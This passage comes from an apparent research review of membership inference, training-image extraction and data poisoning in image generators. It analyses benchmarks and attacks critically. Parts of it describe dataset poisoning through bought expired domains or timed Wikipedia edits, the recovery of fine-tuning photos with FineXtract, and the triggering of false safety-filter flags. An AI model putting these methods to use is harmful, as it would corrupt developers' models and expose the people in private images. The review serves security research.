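| CommonCanvas-XL | CommonCatalog (Creative Commons pictures) | COCO | 1 | 58% |
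| Kohaku-XL | HakuBooru (comic pictures) | HakuBooru, held out | 1 | 56% |

The accuracies are averages of the reported rates for members and non-members. The 85% was measured on the images used to place the plane, and the others on fresh images.

Liang and You then ran SecMI, PIA and PFAMI, which compares the loss on an image with the loss on slightly cropped versions of it. They also ran the gradient-based classifier GSA and a "blind" classifier that uses only the images, not the generator. They trained both classifiers on 2,500 members and 2,500 non-members and tested them on another 5,000 images.

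| Members and non-members | SecMI, AUROC | PIA, AUROC | PFAMI, AUROC | Best TPR of the three at 1% FPR | GSA, accuracy | Blind classifier, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA and FFHQ | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 49.9% | 97% | 99% |
| LAION and COCO | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 31.2% | 89% | 89% |
| LAION and translated LAION | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 1.6% | 72% | 53% |
| CommonCatalog and COCO | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1.2% | 89% | 86% |
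| HakuBooru, split | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.2% | 57% | 56% |

The three loss-based attacks perform much worse in the last three rows. A TPR of 1.6% means the attack found 39 of 2,500 members, where guessing would find 25. On the fresh images, the same threshold found 26. A faulty implementation is unlikely to explain the drop, because the scores in the first two rows are close to those originally reported for these attacks.

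In four of the five rows, a blind classifier, which uses no information about the generator, does about as well as GSA or better. This includes CommonCanvas, whose shift Liang and You call minor. The blind classifier's 86% there suggests that the shift is large and that a plane through three numbers is too crude to detect it. GSA's 89% on that model is therefore poor evidence of a membership signal.

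GSA's 72% on Stable Diffusion is more interesting because the blind classifier reached only 53%. Gradients may well carry some information about membership even after a single pass. But the gradients of a text-to-image model also depend on the caption, and the non-members' captions are machine translations, which a classifier given only images can't detect. GSA also misclassified 27% of fresh non-members as members, at a threshold that gave no more than 1% FPR on the images used to train its classifier. And it needs thousands of images with known membership, which an outsider rarely has.

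The comic pictures provide the cleanest comparison because members and non-members come from one collection. Kohaku-XL is a version of SDXL fine-tuned with one pass over 5.2 million pictures. None of the attacks did much better than guessing on it, which suggests that they can't detect a single exposure to an image.

### How LAION-MI matches members with non-members

The translated images in CopyMark come from the source that Dubiński and colleagues used for their dataset, LAION-MI. They built it without changing Stable Diffusion, as follows:

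1. They drew members from LAION Aesthetics v2 5+, a part of LAION that CompVis used to train Stable Diffusion v1.4.
2. They drew non-members from the part of LAION with captions in languages other than English, which LAION's makers had translated by machine. They kept only images above the same aesthetic score.
3. For each candidate non-member, they retrieved up to 40 similar images from LAION. If the nearest one in the English part was too close, measured on CLIP vectors, they discarded the candidate. This removed about 75% of the candidates.
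4. They trained a series of classifiers to tell the two groups' captions apart, and kept only those members that every classifier mistook for non-members.

They then inspected 300 of the remaining non-members and found no duplicates, which puts the true duplicate rate below 3/300, or 1%, with about 95% confidence. The last step was necessary because a simple classifier had separated the original captions from the translated ones with 90% accuracy.

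The procedure removes large differences between members and non-members, but it has side effects. The surviving members have English captions that resemble translations, so they aren't typical of Stable Diffusion's training data. The remaining non-members are images without a close relative in the English part of LAION, while members were not checked for close relatives. If that makes the non-members more unusual, a model may denoise them less accurately for reasons unrelated to membership.

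Cha and colleagues found that members' captions in LAION-MI fit their images better than non-members' captions do, as measured by CLIP. Clumsy translation may explain the difference. Using this fit as the membership score, without querying Stable Diffusion, gave an AUROC of 0.668. When they sorted the images into 20 bins by caption fit and kept equal numbers of members and non-members in each bin, the AUROC fell to 0.503.

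### The best results on pretrained Stable Diffusion

Cha and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion v1.5 on 6,400 members and 6,400 non-members matched in this way. For this test, they report the TPR at 5% FPR, a looser standard than the 1% they used for fine-tuned models. SD-MIA, a method from 2026, needs only finished images.

| Test | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.500 | 5.0% |
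| SecMI | 0.512 | 6.3% |
| PFAMI | 0.516 | 6.6% |
| PIA | 0.521 | 7.2% |
| Plain loss | 0.527 | 7.2% |
| CLiD, weighted sum | 0.557 | 7.5% |
| SD-MIA | 0.571 | 11.2% |
| LoFIT | 0.602 | 10.1% |

LoFIT had the best AUROC, although SD-MIA found slightly more members at a 5% false positive rate. LoFIT's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95 on fine-tuned versions of v1.4. Its AUROC on the pretrained model fell to 0.546 when captions from BLIP-2 replaced the originals.

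Lian and colleagues obtained similar results for the older attacks on versions 1.4 and 1.5, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.53. At 1% FPR, the plain loss attack found 0.2% of members, fewer than the 1% that random guessing would find. Their frequency filter, which had helped a lot on fine-tuned models, added less than half a percentage point to the average AUROC here, because the underlying attacks measured hardly any signal for it to bring out.

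Liang and You suggest that the random variation in the loss may be larger than the gap that one pass leaves between members and non-members. LoFIT averages over 48 combinations of step and noise, which should reduce this variation, but the gap it measures is smaller on pretrained Stable Diffusion than on a model fine-tuned on Flickr30k. On the fine-tuned model, the point of lowest loss in the direction of another caption's prediction was about 3.6 times as far away for a typical non-member as for a typical member, compared with 1.4 times on the pretrained model.

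LoFIT's AUROC of 0.602 is too high to be chance with 12,800 images, but the choice of captions may have raised it a little. Cha and colleagues used seven alternative captions for this main result, and with 36 the AUROC was 0.573.

The remaining differences between the two groups are a more serious worry. When a caption describes an image badly, the model may well predict better without it, and LoFIT counts this room for improvement as evidence of non-membership. A poorly translated caption could therefore make an image score as a non-member even if the model had trained on neither group. Matching the groups on CLIP's measure of fit reduces this risk but does not remove it. A useful check would be to run LoFIT on the same images with CommonCanvas, whose training data came from a different collection. If the AUROC stayed near 0.6, most of the apparent signal would come from the images and captions.

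Even if the whole signal is real, it is of little use for accusing anyone of training on a particular image. If 100 of 10,000 images were members, LoFIT would flag about 10 members and 495 non-members at a 5% false positive rate, so only about one accusation in 50 would be correct. If half of the 10,000 images were members, it would flag 505 members and 250 non-members. Two thirds of the accusations would then be correct, compared with half if the images were picked at random.

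Liang and You warn against using membership tests as evidence in copyright cases. They add that a claim of copying requires the model's output to resemble the protected work, which a membership score doesn't show. This argument applies to complaints about outputs. A photographer who objects to a developer copying her pictures for training would still want to know whether they were in the data, and the main obstacle for her is the tests' false alarms.

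### SD-MIA and the disputed benchmark

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, designed SD-MIA for customers of closed services. They assume that, after training, small changes to the wording of a member's caption leave the generated picture much the same, while such changes to a non-member's caption alter it more.

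SD-MIA uses a language model to rewrite the caption in three ways, changing the wording, the artistic style or the content. The attacker requests ten pictures for each rewritten caption. For the candidate x and a generated picture x̂, an automatic captioner writes descriptions d and d̂, and the similarity is

$$s = \langle h_v(x),\, h_v(\hat x)\rangle + \langle h_t(d),\, h_t(\hat d)\rangle$$

where h_v and h_t are CLIP's image and text encoders. SD-MIA averages only the highest similarities, because a model that has memorised a picture should come close to it at least occasionally. It then subtracts the corresponding value for the original caption.

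Qi and colleagues also used LAION-MI and report better results than Cha and colleagues found when they reran SD-MIA.

| Test of SD-MIA on Stable Diffusion v1.5 | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 0.659 | 13.7% |
| Cha and colleagues, all non-members | 0.611 | – |
| Cha and colleagues, matched non-members | 0.571 | 11.2% |

Matching accounts for 0.04 of the difference. The other 0.05 must have another source, such as the images drawn or the settings. Cha and colleagues were also testing a competitor's method. Qi and colleagues' five runs varied by only about 0.013, so random variation between runs probably doesn't explain all of the remaining difference.

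Cha and colleagues also used SD-MIA to compare the non-members they had kept with those they had discarded. Stable Diffusion had trained on neither group, yet the AUROC was 0.635, higher than the 0.571 for members against matched non-members. SD-MIA's scores therefore depend strongly on differences unrelated to membership. Qi and colleagues had checked LAION-MI for such differences with a classifier on CLIP vectors, which was only 53% accurate, but this check evidently missed differences in how well the captions fit their images.

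For newer models, Qi and colleagues built FlickrMIA-25, a dataset with LAION images as members and photographs posted on Flickr since January 2025 as non-members. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, SD-MIA reached an AUROC of 0.669. SecMI scored 0.347 in the same test, so far below the 0.5 expected from guessing that it must have picked up a strong difference between members and non-members, but in the wrong direction. Reversing its answers would give 0.653, almost as good as SD-MIA. The most likely reason is that the Flickr photographs are easier to denoise than the LAION images, which would mean that this benchmark has a distribution shift too.

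Neither the LoFIT paper nor the SD-MIA paper reports a test on the comic pictures in CopyMark. Because the members and non-members in that set come from the same collection, such a test would help greatly to establish what the two methods measure.

### Feeding the picture back to the model

Bohacek and Farid (2025), in *GenAI Confessions*, also use only finished images, and report that their test finds 74% to 90% of members at 1% FPR. It works on services that accept an image and a prompt and let the user set how far the output may depart from the image. At each of six settings, the attacker generates ten images from the candidate and records the distance between the candidate and the closest one. These distances should be smaller for members. A simple classifier then predicts membership from the six distances.

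| Model | Members | Non-members | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v2.1, fine-tuned | 100 street photographs | similar photographs and DALL-E pictures | 74% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 74 images that the model is known to reproduce | DALL-E 2 pictures made from the same captions | 90% |
| Midjourney v6 | 10 images that the model is known to reproduce | Stable Diffusion 3 pictures made from the same captions | not measured |

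None of these tests uses ordinary members of a released model's training data. The test on street photographs has the same over-training problem, since Bohacek and Farid fine-tuned the model on only 100 of them. In the other two rows, they chose members that earlier work had shown the model reproduces, so it is expected that the output stays close to the original. Image generators made all the non-members in those rows, so a detector of AI-generated pictures could separate the groups without querying the model. With only 74 non-members, an FPR of 1% allows no false alarms, so a single mistake could change the result.

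The method may still be useful for finding memorised pictures. Bohacek and Farid argue that it also works on the much larger class of images that a model trained on but did not memorise. Their evidence comes from the fine-tuned model, and the results on LAION-MI give good reason to doubt that the method would work on an image the model processed only once.

### Membership in a closed model

Qi and colleagues also applied SD-MIA to DALL-E 3, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, using FlickrMIA-25. They report that it beat the best earlier black-box test on all three and conclude that reliable membership inference is possible on such services. This conclusion requires knowing which images the models trained on. The photographs from 2025 are reasonably safe non-members, but they offer no proof that OpenAI or Google trained these models on LAION. Their experiment shows that SD-MIA can tell LAION images from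 recent Flickr photographs, but the models' training data may not be the reason. A model could come closer to older web images because they show more common subjects.

Captions are another difficulty, because OpenAI used an automatic captioner for DALL-E 3. Even if LAION images were in its training data, the model may have learned them with different descriptions. SD-MIA tests for a region around the original caption, and it is unclear why a model trained rarely or never on that caption would have such a region.

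Pictures taken after a closed model's release can't be in its training data, so an outsider can use them to estimate a test's false-positive rate, at least for similar pictures. Estimating the true-positive rate requires confirmed members, which can be identified only from the developer's records or when the model reproduces a picture almost exactly. An artist could also plan ahead by making 200 similar pictures, publishing 100 chosen at random and keeping the rest private. If the two groups' test scores on a later model differed by more than chance would explain, the model had probably trained on some of the published pictures. Choosing at random avoids a dataset shift between the groups, but the method doesn't work for pictures that are already online.

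## Reproduced training images and tests of whole datasets

Liang and You found that a membership score for a single picture reveals little about a large model that processed the picture only once or twice. Someone who wants stronger proof can try to make the model reproduce the picture, or can test a whole collection of pictures together.

### Finding copies in a model's output

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, searched for training images in the output of Stable Diffusion v1.4. The model had 160 million training images, so they concentrated on the ones they thought most likely to come back, which were the duplicates:

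1. They turned every training image into a CLIP vector and counted images with very similar vectors as near-duplicates.
2. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in total.
3. For each caption, they looked for a group of at least ten pictures that were all nearly identical. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, so such a group suggests that the model has memorised something.
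4. They compared the pictures in these groups with the training images.

Plain pixel distance worked poorly in step 3 because many unrelated pictures share a grey background. Nasr and colleagues therefore cut each picture into 16 tiles and used the distance between the least similar pair of tiles.

They found 94 training images that the model had reproduced almost exactly, and 13 more near-copies when they inspected the 1,000 most likely candidates by eye. (They give the total as 109, although 94 and 13 make 107.) That is roughly one image for every 3,200 captions. The search for groups was precise, identifying 50 memorised images before its first false alarm. They defined a copy strictly, so a recognisable portrait of Barack Obama did not count because it matched no particular photograph.

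Most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, only about one in every million training images. The search started from duplicated images, so it doesn't measure how often the model reproduces an image that occurs once. More than half of the copies were photographs of a recognisable person, and 35% of the originals carried an explicit copyright notice restricting reuse.

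Nasr and colleagues also tested Imagen, a larger model that Google had not released. It reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated images, which they call a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion's. The comparison is unfair, because the Stable Diffusion rate covers 350,000 captions, most of them for less duplicated images. In a second, more convincing test, they tried to extract the training images that were least like any others. Imagen reproduced three out of 500, all of which occurred only once in its data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none out of 10,000. Duplication therefore makes copying much more likely but isn't necessary for it.

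### Duplicates, deduplication and GANs

Nasr and colleagues trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and generated about a million pictures. They compared these directly with the training images and counted a picture as a copy if it was unusually close to one training image relative to its average distance from the 50 nearest. They used this relative measure because a fixed distance limit mostly picked out blue skies. They found copies of 1,280 training images, or about 2.5% of CIFAR-10.

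They then removed 5,275 near-duplicates from the dataset and trained again. The number of copied images fell by 23%, from 1,280 to 986. The 1,280 came from 16 models, but Nasr and colleagues describe the 986 as coming from one model, so removing duplicates may not be the only reason for the drop. They expect deduplication to help more with web-scale data, where copying depended more strongly on duplicates. Most developers at the time removed only images with identical addresses and captions, which misses copies of a picture that many websites have cropped or compressed differently.

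In the same study, duplicated images were the hardest to test for membership, although they are the easiest to extract. If a dataset contains two copies of a picture and only one is in the training half, the other counts as a non-member even though the model has learned the picture.

Five published GANs reproduced between 49 and 150 of CIFAR-10's non-duplicated images in a million outputs, fewer than the 232 and 301 that two published diffusion models reproduced. The best of these GANs had the same FID as the diffusion model that copied 301, so better image quality doesn't explain the difference.

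The two kinds of model also tended to memorise the same images. A StyleGAN trained on half of CIFAR-10 reproduced 361 images, including 244 of the 1,280 that the diffusion models had reproduced. Nasr and colleagues would have expected an overlap of about ten by chance. Some images therefore seem easier to memorise regardless of the model's design, although duplicates in CIFAR-10 could account for part of the overlap.

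A developer can measure memorisation before release by adding some unique pictures of random noise to the training data and keeping others back. When Nasr and colleagues did this, some of the added pictures reached the maximum on their leakage measure after appearing only twice. They also tried DP-SGD, but training failed to converge on CIFAR-10 even with ε at about 50.

A near-identical copy of a particular photograph is very unlikely to arise by chance, so it is strong evidence that the model trained on that photograph or something very close to it, even without a set of known non-members for comparison. SilentBadDiffusion is a reason for some caution, because it reassembled pictures from their parts. Failing to extract a picture does not prove that it was absent from the training data, because models reproduce so few of their training images.

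### Extraction from fine-tuned models

People who fine-tune a model on a handful of pictures often publish the result. An attacker can then compare it with the public model it is based on. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, use this comparison in a method called FineXtract. They assume that fine-tuning moves the model part of the way from its old distribution p_θ to the distribution q of the new pictures:

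$$p_{\theta'}(x) \propto p_\theta(x)^{1-\lambda}\, q(x)^{\lambda}$$

Here λ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the amount of fine-tuning. Solving for q and rewriting the result as noise predictions gives

$$\epsilon_q = \epsilon_{\theta'} + (w-1)(\epsilon_{\theta'} - \epsilon_\theta), \qquad w = 1/\lambda$$

For example, if fine-tuning has gone halfway, w is 2, and the attacker doubles the change that fine-tuning made to the prediction. Generation with these exaggerated predictions should end near the new pictures. FineXtract generates many candidates, groups similar ones and keeps the most central picture of each group.

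The table shows the share of fine-tuning pictures that the attack recovered from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and from ten models published on Hugging Face. An automated copy detector scored how similar each recovered picture was to the original. The strict standard requires a score above 0.7, and the loose one requires a score above 0.6. "Ordinary guidance" exaggerates the effect of the caption and doesn't use the original model.

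| Fine-tuned on | Fine-tuning method | Ordinary guidance, strict | FineXtract, strict | Ordinary guidance, loose | FineXtract, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 paintings by one artist | DreamBooth | 3% | 6% | 11% | 22% |
| 10 paintings by one artist | LoRA | 0% | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| 4–6 photographs of an object | DreamBooth | 15% | 25% | 36% | 45% |
| 4–6 photographs of an object | LoRA | 1% | 4% | 5% | 18% |
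| Models from Hugging Face | DreamBooth | 4% | 13% | 20% | 38% |
| Models from Hugging Face | LoRA | 0% | 2% | 4% | 11% |

The paper's abstract reports a success rate of about 20% in most cases, but this is true only by the loose standard. By the strict one, FineXtract reached 20% in one of six table rows. Still, anyone who publishes a DreamBooth model of their own face should assume that a few of the training photographs could be recovered from it. Models fine-tuned with LoRA leaked much less, and the attack became harder with more training pictures.

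FineXtract needs the weights of both models. By default it also uses the training caption, which an attacker can partly recover by comparing the weights. Two ways of altering the pictures during fine-tuning lowered the loose success rate from 35% to 8% and 3% in one test, but also made the model's output largely unusable.

### Steering generation with a membership score

Generating pictures at random and searching them for copies wastes most of the computation. *MGE* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a membership test to steer the model while it generates. At some denoising steps, the program estimates the finished picture and calculates its PIA score. It then adjusts the picture to make the score more like that of a training image.

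Steering alone often produced pictures that scored well but had poor detail and matched no training image. Mei and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging the adjustment over several altered versions of the picture, for example with shifted colours. The table shows how many different training images their method recovered, compared with the better of two versions of generating and filtering.

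| Model's training data | Pictures generated | Generate and filter | MGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 131,072 | 55 | 141 |
| CIFAR-100 | 131,072 | 129 | 358 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 131,072 | 41 | 163 |
| LAION (Stable Diffusion v1.5) | 250,000 | 7 | 27 |

The membership signal clearly contributes, since the same procedure without it recovered only six CIFAR-10 images. Replacing PIA with weaker tests also lowered the count, to 70 with SecMI and 33 with the plain loss. But the figure of 141 seems sensitive to steering strength. It dropped to 70 with slightly weaker steering and 58 with slightly stronger steering, compared with 55 from generating and filtering. The CIFAR-100 result ranged only from 346 to 358 across three runs, but Mei and colleagues don't report how it changes with steering strength.

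Mei and colleagues also list 123 copies from a model trained on animal faces and 23 from one trained on human faces. They relaxed the standard for a copy because these models rarely reproduce anything closely. A picture counted if its distance from one training image was at most 65% of its average distance from the 50 nearest, instead of 45%. These counts are fair for comparing methods on the same model, but the looser standard makes them weaker evidence that the model leaks its training images.

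The attack normally requires the model's weights. A variant that only queries the denoiser recovered 118 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 141 for the usual attack, but an ordinary image service gives users neither the weights nor direct access to the denoiser.

### Adding up weak signals

Most training images never reappear in a model's output. Their owner can still test whether the model was trained on them by combining weak membership scores from many images, as in Hilprecht and colleagues' test of sets. This approach is called dataset inference, and *CDI* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to diffusion models.

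The owner needs a suspect set, which the developer may have used, and a held-out set of similar pictures that the developer can't have used. For each picture, CDI computes several membership signals, and a scoring model combines them into one number. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) lists the plain loss, SecMI, PIA and CLiD among these signals, so the verifier needs access to the denoiser. A statistical test then checks whether the suspect pictures score higher on average than the held-out ones by more than chance would explain. Dubiński and colleagues report that as few as 70 pictures can give over 99% confidence.

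A simple calculation shows why such a small number is plausible. Suppose that the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of the same width, and that the test has an AUROC of A on single pictures. With n pictures in each set, the difference between the two averages, measured in standard errors, will be about

$$z \approx \sqrt{n}\;\Phi^{-1}(A)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A confidence of 99% requires a z of 2.33. With an AUROC of 0.60, like LoFIT's on pretrained Stable Diffusion, z reaches this value at about 80 pictures per set. With 0.527, like that of the plain loss, it takes about 1,200. (At these sizes, the test would succeed about half the time, so a careful owner would want more.)

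A positive result means that the developer probably used at least part of the suspect set. It doesn't identify which pictures, or how many.

### False findings from a shifted comparison set

The same formula shows how a small difference between the held-out and suspect pictures can produce a false finding. Suppose that a model was trained on neither set, but the suspect pictures are a little easier to denoise, so the scores separate the two sets with an AUROC of 0.53. With 100 pictures in each set, z would average 0.75, and the test would usually find nothing. With 1,000 it would average 2.4, and with 5,000, 5.3. More data reduces random error but makes this false finding more likely, and a stricter confidence level only increases the number of pictures needed to produce it.

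This has happened in tests on language models. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) compared blog posts that the model had never trained on, and the small difference in their topics caused many false positives. The paper also warns that an author could falsely accuse a developer by deliberately choosing unsuitable held-out texts.

Artists face the same difficulty without any bad intent. Their unpublished pictures are often sketches, rejects or later works, and a model may denoise these better or worse for reasons unrelated to training. A useful check would be to run the test on a model whose training ended before the suspect pictures existed. If the test also indicates that this model was trained on them, it is detecting a difference between the published and unpublished pictures.

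If no held-out set exists, the owner can try to generate one. But generated items differ from real ones too, and the resulting error can go in either direction. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) examined a method for language models that first measures how well a classifier can tell real texts from synthetic ones, then checks whether membership signals improve on this. With small datasets, the classifier alone did so well that the membership signals hardly helped. The method missed nearly all the texts the models had trained on and was right in only 12 of 32 cases. The problem largely disappeared when the text generator had much more training data.

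### Estimating how much of a dataset was used

Owners may also want to know what share of their pictures a developer used, since American fair-use law considers the amount taken. An earlier method, DUCI, needs a held-out set as well as shadow models. Łapacz and colleagues estimate that a single shadow model for an image generator with 1.5 billion parameters takes more than 1,500 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Their own method, NU-DUI, needs neither:

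1. An image-to-image generator paraphrases each suspect picture. The paraphrases are new, so they serve as synthetic non-members.
2. The generator's autoencoder compresses and rebuilds each original suspect picture, which gives it similar traces of artificial generation.
3. NU-DUI computes membership signals for both sets on the suspect model.
4. It estimates what mixture of members and non-members would explain the suspect scores.

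The generator in step 1 must have a different design from the suspect model. A diffusion model tends to have a low loss on any picture that a diffusion model made, so if both were diffusion models, the paraphrases would look like members of the training set.

For step 4, let p_U be the distribution of scores in the suspect set, p_M that of members and p_N that of non-members. If a share π of the suspect pictures are members, then

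$$p_U(s) = \pi\,p_M(s) + (1-\pi)\,p_N(s)$$

One way to estimate π is to find the largest multiple of p_N that fits underneath p_U. What remains should be members. In this invented example, a high score suggests membership:

| Pictures | Low score | Medium score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic non-members | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Suspect set | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The multiple can't exceed 0.6, because 0.6 times 50% already accounts for all the low scores in the suspect set. The estimate is therefore 60% non-members and 40% members.

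This is correct only if members almost never get low scores, because the method counts low-scoring members as non-members, which makes its estimate too low. (Łapacz and colleagues state this condition in reverse, as a range of scores that only members have, which doesn't fit their formula.) For web-scale models, members and non-members have almost the same scores, so the estimate would tend towards zero even with a perfect comparison set.

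Łapacz and colleagues tested NU-DUI on five models trained on ImageNet. One is a diffusion model and four are autoregressive, meaning they build a picture by predicting its pieces in sequence. The table gives the average error in the estimated share, in percentage points, for 1,000 suspect pictures. Each range covers four ways of estimating the mixture.

| Model | Real held-out pictures | Synthetic non-members only | With autoencoded suspects |
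|---|---|---|---|
| RAR-XL | 5–11 | 8–10 | 8–11 |
| RAR-XXL | 4–9 | 6–8 | 6–8 |
| VAR-24 | 8–17 | 10–13 | 11–13 |
| VAR-30 | 4–10 | 6–10 | 10 |
| DiT-RF-XL (diffusion) | 7–10 | 13–25 | 22–28 |

NU-DUI took 42.5 minutes on one GPU for RAR-XXL, less than 1/2,000 of the time DUCI took with one shadow model. On the autoregressive models, an average error of around ten points is small enough to distinguish light use of a dataset from heavy use.

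NU-DUI performs poorly on the diffusion model. If the true shares run from 10% to 100% in steps of ten, as in one of the paper's experiments, always answering 55% would give an average error of 25 points. NU-DUI did no better than that with two of the four estimators and only slightly better with the others. Using 2,000 suspect pictures instead of 1,000 didn't clearly help, which suggests that a systematic difference between the two sets causes much of the error.

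Łapacz and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that the autoencoding step corrects most of the bias from synthetic non-members. Autoencoding increased the average error in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and estimator and reduced it in four. For the diffusion model, it increased the average error with every estimator.

They also left out the case in which none of the suspect images were in the training data, which matters most to an accused developer. They refer users to ordinary dataset inference for that case, but it needs the held-out set that NU-DUI is meant to replace. With synthetic non-members alone, the estimates were too high when the true share was small, so an estimate of 10% does not rule out that none of the images were used.

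## What has been observed outside the laboratory

Every poisoning experiment assumes that the attacker can get images into a model's training data. Researchers have tested this assumption on the real web without poisoning any data.

### Buying a place in a web dataset

LAION and similar collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer has to download the pictures from those addresses. Whoever controls an address at the time of the download decides which picture the developer gets. When the owner of a domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it.

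For *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, researchers from Google, ETH Zurich and two companies measured how much of each dataset was for sale in this way in 2022 and 2023. The values in the last two columns are minimums.

| Dataset | Released | Pictures | On expired domains | Share that $1,000 would buy | Full downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
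| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for $60 a year. Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of COYO-700M, which took nearly a year to collect, on the day it was released.

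To count downloads, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset, logged the requests and answered every one with an error message. They counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90% of the listed pictures on their domains and those pictures made up at least half of its requests. By this strict measure, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. The logs don't show how many of these visitors trained an image generator.

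Someone buying domains can choose ones whose captions suit the attack, but can't change the captions. In a test on a local copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 pictures made Stable Diffusion's safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. An attacker could use this to get someone else's harmless pictures blocked.

A second route needs only a few minutes of control over a Wikipedia article. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but many developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia makes on the 1st and 20th of each month. Each snapshot copies the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can predict when a given article will be copied and edit it just before. The edit then stays in the snapshot even after editors remove it from the live article. This mainly threatens language models, although some image datasets also list pictures from Wikipedia articles.

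### Has anyone done it?

The same researchers looked for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now served different images. They found one in CC-3M, owned by a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement, and none in LAION-400M.

This is decent evidence that nobody had used expired domains for a large, crude attack by August 2022, but weaker evidence against a careful one. By then, about 4.2 million of LAION-400M's 5.6 million domains served at least one altered picture, and the researchers inspected only a few thousand of them. Their automatic comparison used CLIP vectors, so it could also miss changes that barely affected those vectors. There would also be no change of ownership to find if an attacker posted poisoned pictures on a site they had always owned.

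The obvious defence is to publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets studied added such checks after the researchers warned them, but three released in 2023 had none. However, about 175 million of LAION-400M's pictures, or 43%, had changed within five months, mostly for innocent reasons as far as anyone can tell, and a developer who rejected every altered file would lose them all.

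There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of poisoning in a commercial image generator. The closest recent report, the OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), describes a covert trade in planting false data in AI models. This entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents is poor evidence about image generators because it seems to concern language models and an AI system wrote the summary. *Data poisoning*, an overview by the security vendor Vectra AI, reports that none of the surveys it checked gives a figure for how often poisoning happens.

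### Millions of downloads of Glaze and Nightshade

Artists are the people most openly trying to affect image generators through their training data. Glaze came out in March 2023, and TRT World's *Artists employ tech weapons against AI copycats* put its downloads at 1.6 million before Nightshade existed. Nightshade, a tool by Shan and colleagues, passed 250,000 downloads in its first five days. The University of Cambridge later put the combined total at almost nine million, and LightShed's website puts it at 8.8 million.

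These figures show strong demand, but they don't show how many artists use the tools or how many pictures they have protected. One person may download a tool several times as new versions appear. The University of Chicago's *Glaze* page, for example, lists version 2.1, which its makers changed to resist a new attack, and version 2.2, which supports newer graphics cards. Someone may also try the program once and give up, or protect hundreds of pictures with a single copy.

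If each of the nine million downloads had led to one protected picture on the web, those pictures would make up less than 0.2% of a collection of five billion. That is more than some attacks require, but the pictures would be spread over thousands of subjects, and those treated with Glaze aren't meant to corrupt what a model learns about a word. Nobody seems to have measured how many protected pictures developers collect, or shown that Nightshade has damaged a model in public use.

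Some website owners try a cruder method, a program called Kudurru from the startup Spawning. It detects mass downloading and lets the owner block the visitor or send a picture that doesn't match the request. TRT World reported that more than a thousand websites had joined. Kudurru uses the same weakness as the expired domains, except that the person who swaps the pictures already owns the website. A developer who uses an automatic captioner would probably give the wrong picture a correct caption, so Kudurru may protect the original picture better than it poisons the model.

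### Malware in files that people share as models

Model-sharing sites have had many security incidents, but the documented ones involve malware rather than backdoors in a model's weights. A backdoor in the weights changes the pictures the model generates and doesn't affect the user's computer. The two are easy to confuse because security companies also call malware a "backdoor" when it gives an attacker access to a computer. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, an early report from 2024, uses the word in this sense.

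Much of the malware relies on pickle, a Python format for saving data. A pickle file can contain code that runs as soon as somebody loads the file. Hugging Face developed a safer format, safetensors, but pickle remains common. *PickleBall* (2025) followed repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month for about two years, and found that those offering only safer formats had few downloads compared with those that included pickle files.

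*DITTO* (2026) gives more recent figures for popular new repositories on Hugging Face. It found 9,544 pickle files in 929 repositories. Hugging Face's own scanner had labelled 8,859 of them:

| Label | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 65.9% |
| Caution | 2,998 | 33.8% |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% |

The 21 files may not all be attacks, since Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that code inside a model file is often harmless. The sample covers popular repositories, so it may well miss attacks uploaded to obscure ones. A "safe" label means only that the scanner found nothing.

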